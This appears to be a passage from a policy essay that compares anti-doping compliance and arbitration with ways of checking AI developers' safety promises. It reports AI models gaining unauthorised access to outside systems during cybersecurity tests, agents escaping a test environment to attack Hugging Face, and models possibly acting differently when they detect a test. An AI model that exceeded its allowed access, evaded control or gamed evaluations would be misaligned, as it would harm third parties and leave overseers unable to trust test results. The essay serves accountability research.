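USADA called the plan a "slap in the face" as a response to the Chinese case. That criticism has some merit, because the rule would not have affected that case, which began at a domestic competition and concerned how a national agency handled its own athletes' results. But a host agency has an obvious conflict of interest, even if it does good work. If the United States wants independent scrutiny of China's testing, it has weak grounds for objecting to independent scrutiny of its own.

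### How CAS chooses its arbitrators

CAS can correct WADA if WADA accuses a signatory unfairly, but the Olympic movement also helps to run CAS. The International Council of Arbitration for Sport oversees the court, manages its finances and decides who may sit as an arbitrator. The council had 20 members when the best-known challenge to CAS's independence arose. The IOC, the international federations and the national Olympic committees each appointed four. Those 12 chose four more to protect athletes' interests, and the 16 chose the last four from outside these organisations.

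Parties can appoint only arbitrators on the council's list. In an ordinary appeal, each side picks one, and the head of the CAS appeals division, whom the council elects, picks the president of the panel. In compliance cases, the two arbitrators choose the president from the short special list that the Russian side objected to in 2020.

In many cases the parties pay the arbitrators' fees in advance, and the panel decides at the end who must ultimately pay them. When an athlete appeals an international federation's disciplinary decision, CAS normally covers the fees, and the athlete pays a filing charge of 1,000 Swiss francs. Each party still pays its own lawyers and experts. A federation that appears before CAS year after year also knows the arbitrators far better than an athlete who appears once.

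In most sports, an athlete who dislikes this arrangement can avoid it only by giving up competition.

### Mutu and Pechstein

Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, lost at CAS in 2009 after the International Skating Union banned her for two years over abnormal blood values. She argued in the German courts that she had no real choice but to accept arbitration. A Munich court agreed in January 2015, but Germany's highest civil court rejected that reasoning in June 2016, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *How the European Court for Human Rights Interferes in (Sports) Arbitration* (2018) recounts. In 2022 the German Constitutional Court set aside the 2016 ruling because CAS's rules had not guaranteed her a public hearing.

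Pechstein had meanwhile taken Switzerland to the European Court of Human Rights. So had Adrian Mutu, a Romanian footballer whom CAS had ordered to pay his former club, Chelsea, about 17 million euros. The court decided both cases in October 2018, in *Case of Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland*. It found that Pechstein had not freely accepted arbitration, because refusing would have meant giving up her living. Mutu, by contrast, could have used the ordinary courts under his contract.

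A majority of the judges held that CAS was sufficiently independent. They accepted that sports organisations had real influence over who was appointed as an arbitrator, but did not think this proved that the arbitrators on the list favoured those organisations. But the judges found that CAS had violated Pechstein's right to a fair trial by refusing her a public hearing. The Swiss and Cypriot judges dissented on independence, and criticised the influence of interested groups on CAS and on the choice of arbitrators.

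The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) welcomed the judgment as recognition of its independence. That is a fair reading of the result, but the judgment also established that the arbitration was compulsory for athletes like Pechstein, a finding athletes' lawyers have used ever since.

### Semenya and the narrow Swiss appeal

A party that loses at CAS can ask the Swiss Federal Tribunal to set the award aside on five grounds. It can argue that the panel was improperly formed, that the panel was wrong about its own jurisdiction, that it went beyond the parties' claims or failed to decide one of them, that it denied a party equal treatment or a chance to be heard, or that the award is incompatible with public policy. The Tribunal does not reconsider the facts or set aside an award for an ordinary legal mistake.

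The public policy ground is especially narrow. The Tribunal repeated several times in 2025 that the outcome of an award, not merely its reasoning, must violate public policy, according to Sportlegis' *International Sports-Related Disputes in 2025 and What to Expect in 2026* (2025). That year it also dismissed every complaint that CAS had denied a party the right to be heard, including one about a panel's treatment of arguments over the authenticity of LIMS data. Valieva asked it to reopen her case, alleging that WADA and RUSADA had withheld an expert report. The Tribunal found no fraud and refused. It granted a similar request in another dispute, where a state court had established that a document linked to the outcome was forged.

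Caster Semenya, a South African runner, challenged this light review. World Athletics had barred some women with naturally high testosterone from certain women's events unless they lowered it. CAS upheld the rules in 2019, and the Swiss Federal Tribunal let the award stand in 2020. On 10 July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights' highest formation, the Grand Chamber, held that Switzerland had denied Semenya a fair hearing. It said the Tribunal should have examined the award with particular rigour, because CAS's jurisdiction was mandatory and exclusive and the case concerned serious personal rights. It found that the Tribunal had failed to do so, especially because the Tribunal interpreted public policy so narrowly, as PILA's *Grand Chamber Finds Switzerland Failed to Ensure Fair Hearing in Semenya Case* (2025) explains.

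The victory was limited because the Grand Chamber declined to rule on her privacy and discrimination complaints, finding no territorial link between her and Switzerland on those issues. It therefore did not decide whether the testosterone rules were lawful. Sportlegis notes that the time limit for reopening her award has passed, and expects Swiss judges to develop something like a proportionality test in future cases.

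A national agency accused of non-compliance might struggle to claim this closer review, because the ruling depended on an individual's personal rights. Athletes barred from competition by a non-compliance decision would have a better argument.

### Seraing and the courts of the European Union

FIFA, world football's governing body, punished the Belgian club RFC Seraing for breaking its rules by selling an investor a share in players' economic rights. CAS largely upheld the punishment, and the Swiss Federal Tribunal confirmed CAS's award. The club also sued in Belgium, where the judges had to decide whether the award prevented them from reexamining the matter.

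On 1 August 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state may not treat a CAS award as final until one of its courts has been able to check it effectively against EU public policy, according to EAPIL's *Foreign Arbitral Awards Must Undergo a Second Look in the EU* (2025). The ruling applies to disputes that concern sport as an economic activity in the EU. The Court described the check as an in-depth review, which judges may begin on their own initiative. They must disregard any national law or sports rule that prevents it.

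Like the judges in Strasbourg, the Court of Justice noted that sports bodies generally impose arbitration on athletes and clubs, but it accepted that they can have legitimate reasons for doing so, such as settling disputes uniformly. As Sportlegis explains, the review covers only the core of EU law, mainly competition rules and the freedoms to work and trade across borders, and national judges may not reopen CAS's findings of fact.

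Defenders of arbitration worry about courts in many countries reviewing the same award. Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* argues that the ruling invites courts to interfere outside the usual procedures for cancelling or enforcing awards. The worry is reasonable, because a ban that holds in one country and fails in another would undermine the common rules that CAS exists to protect. But the federations created the problem by forcing athletes like Pechstein to accept arbitration, whereas a business that freely chooses an arbitrator can fairly be held to its choice.

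The ruling does not bind Switzerland, which is outside the EU. It could still matter in a compliance case if the consequences stopped professional athletes or clubs from earning a living in a member state.

### What the payers can influence

The Olympic movement provides much of CAS's general funding. The European Court of Human Rights did not think this made CAS dependent on the movement, because governments fund state courts and those courts still rule against governments. The comparison is limited because a state judge usually has a secure post, while a CAS arbitrator needs the council to renew their place on the list and then needs to be chosen for a case.

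Still, CAS does rule against powerful sports bodies. In 2025 it held that the international ski federation could not exclude all Russians and Belarusians from Olympic qualifying events because of their nationality, and in 2020 it imposed restrictions for only half the period WADA wanted. These rulings would be surprising from a court that simply served its funders, though they don't prove that every panel is impartial.

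WADA is more vulnerable to pressure from its funders. A large contributor can damage its budget by withholding dues, without proving anything to a tribunal, while Benin, which owed 1,365 dollars for 2026, could withhold its dues with little effect. A government's leverage over WADA therefore depends more on its wealth than on whether its complaint is justified. So far the United States has not got what it wanted. WADA has refused the audit and approved the host-country rule over American objections. These decisions are only a modest test of WADA's independence, because the United States had already stopped paying and lost its vote.

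The federations had more success, as WADA left the host-country rule optional for their own championships. They belong to the Olympic movement, which pays half of WADA's budget. The concerns about cost may have been genuine, but organisations that WADA monitors helped decide how far a rule on independence would apply to their own events.

In the swimmers' case, Cottier found no sign that China had influenced WADA, but WADA had let a national agency ignore the rules and said nothing. When WADA accuses a signatory, CAS can examine the evidence afresh and state courts can then review the award to some extent, but if WADA stays silent, there is no award to review. Better funding would not fix this weakness. The only outside examination of its conduct that WADA arranged in this case came three years later, from an investigator it had chosen.

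## Whether AI safety tests can support a finding of breach

A positive doping test is strong evidence largely because the athlete has so little control over the testing process. An AI developer controls most steps in its own safety tests, including those that produce the evidence a tribunal would need to judge the developer.

| Part of the test | Doping test | AI safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test and when | An anti-doping organisation picks the athlete and normally gives no warning | The developer picks the model version, the tasks and the date |
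| Running the test | A laboratory that WADA has accredited or approved | The developer or a partner it works with; outsiders can test the public version, or more if the developer lets them |
| Repeating it | The B bottle, and stored samples for later analysis | Possible on an exact copy of the model, which usually only the developer has |
| Limit | Any reportable amount or, for some substances, a stated concentration | Often a description in words |
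| Keeping the records | The laboratory and the testing agency, which must also file its test forms in WADA's database | The developer |

### Copies and records

In principle, AI tests should be easier to repeat than doping tests. A laboratory can use up a urine sample, but a second tester with the same model files and instructions could run an AI test as often as necessary. In practice, outsiders usually get only the public version of a model, which can differ from the one the developer tested. For example, developers normally run cybersecurity tests without the safeguards they add to released models. This makes sense if they want to know what the model itself can do, but it means an outsider who gets a lower score from the public version has not shown that the developer's result was wrong.

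Outsiders can also take their own measurements. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has estimated the "time horizon", or roughly how long a software task a model can complete, for many models from the developer Anthropic. In March 2026, METR (2026) used these estimates to review Anthropic's claims about its model Claude Opus 4.6, along with the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results. Such estimates are useful for checking a developer's general picture of a model, but they do not repeat the developer's own tests.

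Records are a bigger problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did during a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. The company came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

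Anthropic reported the omission itself, and nothing in its account suggests concealment. But it noticed the missing transcripts while preparing to show its files to somebody else. WADA already had a whistleblower's copy of the Moscow database when someone altered the original, but a developer that wanted to hide a bad result might hold the only copy of the evidence.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better in one evaluation because their training had improved or because they detected the test.

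### Thresholds in words

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The definitions of High, which AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes, contain no test scores:

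- In biology and chemistry, the model gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.
- In cybersecurity, the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets.
- In AI self-improvement, the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable assistant would have done in 2024.

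A tester could turn the biological definition into an experiment by giving one group of novices the model and another group only the tools of 2021. But the definition doesn't specify how large a difference between the groups is meaningful, so two honest testers could get the same result and disagree about whether the model had reached High. OpenAI would then need to judge whether its safeguards were sufficient, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group, a group of its own leaders. By contrast, an anti-doping laboratory testing for salbutamol only has to compare the measured concentration with a set limit.

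Developers have a good reason to avoid fixed scores, because a test stops being informative once models score close to the maximum. This had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research by August 2026, according to a commentary on the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A developer that had tied its promise to those tests would have needed new tests.

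Developers also change their promises. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic (2026) announced a new version on 24 February 2026, calling the policy a voluntary framework and saying the changes would improve transparency and accountability. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, said it had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

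The policy kept changing after that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, and in August Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Flexibility is useful while the science is still developing, but a company cannot break a promise it has already withdrawn. Anyone alleging a breach would first have to establish which version applied at the time. WADA's rules also change, but a signatory cannot change them on its own.

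### How many attempts

A language model usually generates text partly at random, so it can fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. A promise to test for a dangerous ability therefore means very little unless it includes the number of attempts.

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, and its developer has promised to hold it back if it succeeds during testing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 50 of them produce no success is

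0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 36%.

The model would pass more than a third of the time, much as a doper can pass several random tests. The developer could then truthfully report that it had tested the model 50 times without success.

| Attempts | Chance that this model passes | Highest success rate still plausible after a pass (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 50 | 36% | 5.8% |
| 149 | 5% | 2.0% |
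| 500 | less than 0.01% | 0.6% |

After the model's release, users might not be limited to 50 attempts. Someone who tried 200 times would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer's safeguards stopped them. A test with no successes therefore needs enough attempts to rule out success rates that would matter in use.

More attempts help only if they are reasonably independent. If a broken tool makes the model fail every time, 500 attempts are no more informative than one. The promise also needs to specify the time, tools and instructions the model gets, since a model may fail at something it could otherwise do if the conditions are poor.

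A limit above zero raises another problem, because a model can exceed the limit in a test even if its true success rate is below it. Suppose the developer has promised to hold back any model with a success rate of 2% or more, and a test produces two successes in 50 attempts, or 4%. A model with a true rate of only 1% would produce two or more successes in about 9% of such tests. The developer could argue that its promise concerned the true rate, which nobody can observe directly. Anti-doping limits avoid this argument because they apply to the measured concentration.

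A developer could do the same by promising to hold back any model that succeeds at least once in 150 attempts. This rule would catch the model with a 2% rate about 95% of the time and a model with a 1% rate about 78% of the time. The developer might consider the second result too strict, but nobody would have to argue about what it had promised.

### Publishing only the best result

A fixed number of attempts is not enough if the developer can repeat the whole test and choose which result to publish. The model with a 2% success rate has a 36% chance of passing one series of 50 attempts. If the developer runs three series, the chance that at least one is clean rises to

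1 − (1 − 0.364)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 74%.

With five series it is about 90%. Each published number would be genuine, and a reader who saw only the clean series could not detect the problem.

The best-documented example of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking. Users enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used data from about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had tested many private variants of a model without having to publish all the scores.

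Between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* states that one provider tested 27 variants before making one model public, in second place.

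Selection raises scores even when no variant is better than the others, because the highest of several noisy measurements is on average higher than a single one. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the site. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

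The team also simulated the effect, but its paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The paper acknowledges that several team members worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. LMArena said that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It estimated that testing 50 variants raised a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappeared as new votes came in. It also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

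A company exploits noise when it picks the highest score, so the overlapping margins do not rebut the main point. The margins for the identical copies were roughly 20 points either way. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's lower estimate is plausible for a model with more votes, because they reduce the noise. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that the site's first reply on social media had not addressed companies picking the best of dozens of variants.

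LMArena promised a partial remedy. If a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, the site would mark the published score as provisional until the released model had received 2,000 new votes.

New votes work well for a leaderboard, which keeps measuring a model after its release. They would not help with a safety test that a developer runs once to decide whether to release the model. Trying several variants and releasing the safest is sensible, but the developer should then retest the chosen variant, because its first score probably overstates its safety. The Arena study concerns popularity and is not evidence that any developer has selected safety results in this way, but it does show that the record should include the number of variants and test series.

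### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the closest things so far to an outside verdict on a developer's safety claims. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also describes a pilot assessment, run from 16 February to 16 March 2026, of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

In its 186-page risk report of August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. The argument consists largely of judgements, for instance that models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". The report's limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

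Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after feedback from the company but kept all their conclusions.

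Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but they thought this was mainly due to the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

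METR had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier report, which rated the risk from AI automating research and development as very low. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model.

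In both cases, METR thought the conclusion was probably right but that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. A tribunal would therefore have to know exactly what the developer had promised. METR's October review would help the developer's defence if it had promised only that the risk would be low, but would help the other side if it had promised to show this with adequate evidence.

METR's access has varied from one review to the next. For its March review of Claude Opus 4.6, it received passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The reviewers of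 the misalignment section started work before that announcement and did not have this access.

METR had much more information when it examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

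According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

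The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out its uncertainty. An estimate of 1.97 cannot show whether the true figure is above or below two unless the margin of error is very small. If Anthropic had named one indicator and one formula in advance, a reviewer could at least have said whether the result was above or below two.

METR had better access, but Anthropic could still redact non-public information from what the public saw. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible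 interpretations.

Anthropic's reason is legitimate, since research methods are valuable to competitors. But when the evidence is ambiguous, readers who cannot see it have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty. A tribunal could not fairly base a finding of breach on material that one side had never seen, so it would need some way to examine confidential evidence.

### Which promises a record can settle

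Some promises require only a record of what the developer did, while others require an expert opinion about how dangerous a model is.

| Promise | What would show whether the developer kept it |
|---|---|
| Run a named test on the release version by a certain date | Dated logs, and proof that the tested and released models are the same |
| Make 150 attempts and publish the results of every series | The complete transcripts |
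| Hold the model back after one success until a named safeguard is running | The test result, the release date and the safeguard's logs |
| Publish an outside review within three months | The dated review |
| Release the model only when the safeguards are sufficient | Test records, plus an expert judgement of what is sufficient |
| Keep the risk of a catastrophe low | An expert judgement; the absence of a catastrophe proves little |

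A developer that plans ahead can easily record which model was tested by saving the model's hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The hash almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file, so the developer could compare it with the hash of the released model. Without such a record, a dispute about whether the right version was tested could be as laborious as the one over the Moscow database.

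Logs can also show whether a safeguard was working. According to the August commentary, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model. It had not noticed the gap earlier, and worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk as a result of it. Whether a classifier was running on a given day is a factual question that someone checking the logs regularly should be able to answer much sooner. It is harder to say how much danger the gap caused, because that depends on what people tried to do with the models and what they could have achieved without them.

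Promises that are easy to check can also be worthless. A developer could run a weak test on time, publish every result and learn nothing about the danger. An anti-doping agency can likewise file every test form promptly and still test the wrong athletes. A useful promise has to name a test that experts consider informative, so writing the promise takes some judgement, even if checking compliance later takes none.

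Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has worked on METR's investigations, doubts that verification should come first. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and a company may have trained its models to do well on the benchmarks it reports. Cotra would rather companies and outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

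This is a strong objection to any attempt to rule on whether a risk is low. It has less force against a promise to run a named test a certain number of times, because an outsider can check that without a settled science of AI risk. Developers could also promise to publish the kind of evidence Cotra wants. With a dated list of what they had agreed to publish, an outsider could check whether they had done so, even while scientists still disagreed about what the evidence meant.

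## What a compliance procedure for AI developers could take from anti-doping

An outsider can check a promise that names a test and a number of attempts. Someone still has to do the checking, hear the developer's side and decide on any consequences. WADA and CAS do this in sport, but nobody seems to have proposed them as a model for AI.

Writers on AI governance look to nuclear safeguards more often than to anti-doping. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites about ten works that discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, and notes that most analyses also stress how different the two fields are, partly because private companies play a large role in AI. That difference matters less for anti-doping, because WADA's rules bind private organisations by contract. Lawyers have already considered WADA as a model for other purposes. In *Global Hybrid Public-Private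 Bodies*, Casini (2009) asked whether its partnership of governments and sports bodies could be a model for global administration in general.

### Who judges developers now

Developers are the first to judge whether they have kept their own promises. Outside reviewers such as METR can disagree in public but cannot order a developer to do anything. Government testers can lack that power too. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block its release. If a developer refuses to give the institute early access, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public.

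California has gone further with SB 53, which makes it a legal duty for large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A developer that fails to comply can face a civil penalty of up to 1 million US dollars per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. But only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI at least twice of failing to keep its safety commitments. In February 2026 it said OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 requires developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026). In September the group said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments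 it had promised, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A body like WADA would have had to pursue these complaints or drop them, and its decision could have been appealed.

California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, over a different matter. In July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite signs that its safeguards were too weak. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

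The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The incidents developers must report include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's deceptive evasion of controls "outside of testing" (Regulatory Oversight, 2025, a legal blog). The July agents, however, escaped from a test environment. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers the gap a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

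New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it offers no remedy in late 2026.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the anti-doping model, because several developers have signed the same text. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The code helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing in August 2026, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a technology training firm. Under the act, the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and ask a developer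 to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers are stronger than WADA's, but the Commission makes the first ruling on cases it brings itself, while WADA has to prove a disputed case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

### What reviewers would do

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers hire an independent reviewer to check whether they follow their own frameworks. It leaves aside, as a separate question, whether those frameworks are good enough. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had committed to such reviews by May 2025.

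Before the review, the developer or a firm it hires could turn each vague commitment into controls that can be marked yes or no. For a promise to keep a safety case (the developer's argument that a model is safe) accurate after release, the controls might include naming two people to monitor it and reviewing the threats every quarter. The reviewer would then test a random selection of controls. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms high on compliance experience but low on AI expertise, and rate evaluators like METR the opposite way, so they suggest combining the two.

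Homewood and colleagues' proposal is weakest on what happens after a bad result. Even in the most demanding version, the developer delays only "certain actions", and only until it complies in key areas that it has defined itself. The developer may also decide which of the reviewer's findings it accepts. An athlete with the same rights could choose which laboratory results counted. But the proposal was for voluntary reviews, and a tougher one might have attracted no developers.

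*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for much deeper access. It defines four levels of assurance. A first-level audit takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the developer provides. In a second-level audit, which takes months, auditors see samples of the testing logs, repeat some of the developer's tests and check that the audited model matches the released one. Only the two highest levels are designed to deal with deliberate deception, and these are not yet feasible. The paper draws lessons from finance, aviation, food safety and security testing, and recommends a body to supervise the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation, much as WADA can with laboratories. Its eight recommended next steps do not include a tribunal for disputed findings.

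### An invented case

Suppose a developer has promised to test each new model on 40 dangerous tasks, with 200 attempts per task, and to keep every transcript for two years. If the model succeeds even once, the developer must hold it back until a named safeguard is running. The developer reports no successes and releases the model without that safeguard. Three months later, an outside reviewer asks for transcripts and learns that a contractor has deleted 4,000 of the 8,000, 100 from each task, to save storage space.

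Finding a loss this large is easy. A reviewer who requested ten transcripts at random would discover at least one missing with probability

1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup> ≈ 99.9%.

If only 1% of the files were missing, ten requests would have about a 10% chance of finding a missing one, and the reviewer would need roughly 300 requests for a 95% chance. Having a computer count the files would be simpler. WADA's auditors can compare an agency's files with a central database of test records, but AI has no such database, so the reviewer has to rely on the developer's storage.

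### Grading the failure

The reviewer would next need to know how serious the failure is. WADA grades its requirements in advance, which makes it harder for either side to adjust the grade to suit the case. AI developers could easily copy this. A developer could publish grades alongside its framework, and an agreement between developers could make the grades uniform.

Anti-doping has no exact equivalent to the lost transcripts. WADA classes keeping a record of who handled a sample as High Priority, and answering WADA's questions as Critical. Losing the transcripts should be classed as Critical because they are the only evidence that the developer was entitled to release the model. If an outside body held a second copy, the same deletion would be a minor fault.

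The developer might argue for a lower grade because the surviving transcripts contain no successes. This is fairly good evidence against frequent success, but one success was enough to require the safeguard. If the contractor deleted half the files at random, the chance that every success was deleted is about 3% for a task with five successes and 50% for a task with one. If someone chose which files to delete, the reviewer can't infer anything about the deleted half from the surviving half.

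### Time to correct it

WADA's correction periods for a Critical fault can add up to ten months, which is far too long for AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Within ten months, a developer might have replaced the model and could claim that the case no longer mattered.

Thirty days seems more reasonable, with a short extension if the developer needs computing time. The developer would have to search its backups, repeat the missing attempts on a saved copy of the model and hand over the storage system's records of who had deleted what. If the reviewer had reason to think the model was dangerous, even 30 days would be too long, and the procedure would need something like WADA's fast track.

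Being able to repeat the test is an advantage over anti-doping. Nobody could recreate the results deleted from the Moscow laboratory's computers, but the developer may still have the same model. But new attempts cannot show what happened in the original ones. A model that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts has a 37% chance of passing a series of 200, meaning that it never succeeds. If the developer could lose a bad series and run another, the chance of passing at least one would rise to 60%. The repeat should therefore be longer than the original. With 400 attempts, the same model would pass only 13% of the time.

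In this case the developer repeats the missing attempts within the 30 days and reports no successes. But it refuses to hand over the deletion records because its contract with the storage company is confidential.

WADA can treat an unanswered request as a breach in itself, which matters when the answer might be incriminating. California's dispute with OpenAI shows what can happen without such a rule. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. The state has now gone to court, which may take years to decide what OpenAI should have disclosed.

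### The notice and the 21 days

A compliance body separate from the reviewer should send the formal notice, as WADA does. If the reviewer also acted as prosecutor, staff would be more reluctant to talk and the developer would have more reason to look for a friendlier reviewer. The notice would identify the promise, the evidence, the grade, the proposed consequences and what the developer must do to end them.

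It would also have to identify the version of the framework in force on the day of the test. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks as long as they publish an update within 30 days of a material change. Without a fixed date, a developer could respond to a notice by rewriting its promise about transcripts.

Twenty-one days is a sensible time to respond, because the developer already knows the facts from the correction period and only has to decide whether to dispute them. Under WADA's rule, the allegation would become final if the developer didn't respond. Ordinary courts can also rule against a defendant who never responds, but only after someone files a lawsuit. A compliance body could make an allegation final without a lawsuit only if the developer had agreed to the rule in advance.

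This is the first step that could not work today, because the deadline, the rule on silence and the tribunal's authority all depend on the developer having signed an agreement. A developer that had signed nothing could ignore the notice. Even RUSADA, which had signed the Code, argued for a year about whether it had accepted the later compliance rules.

Suppose, however, that this developer has signed and disputes the notice. It argues that the contractor was at fault, that the repeated attempts have repaired any harm, and that the proposed consequences are excessive.

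### Protecting people who talk to the reviewer

Suppose one of the developer's engineers tells the reviewer that a manager switched off the backups a month before the deletion. The reviewer might never have learned this from the files alone, and the engineer has taken a risk by mentioning it.

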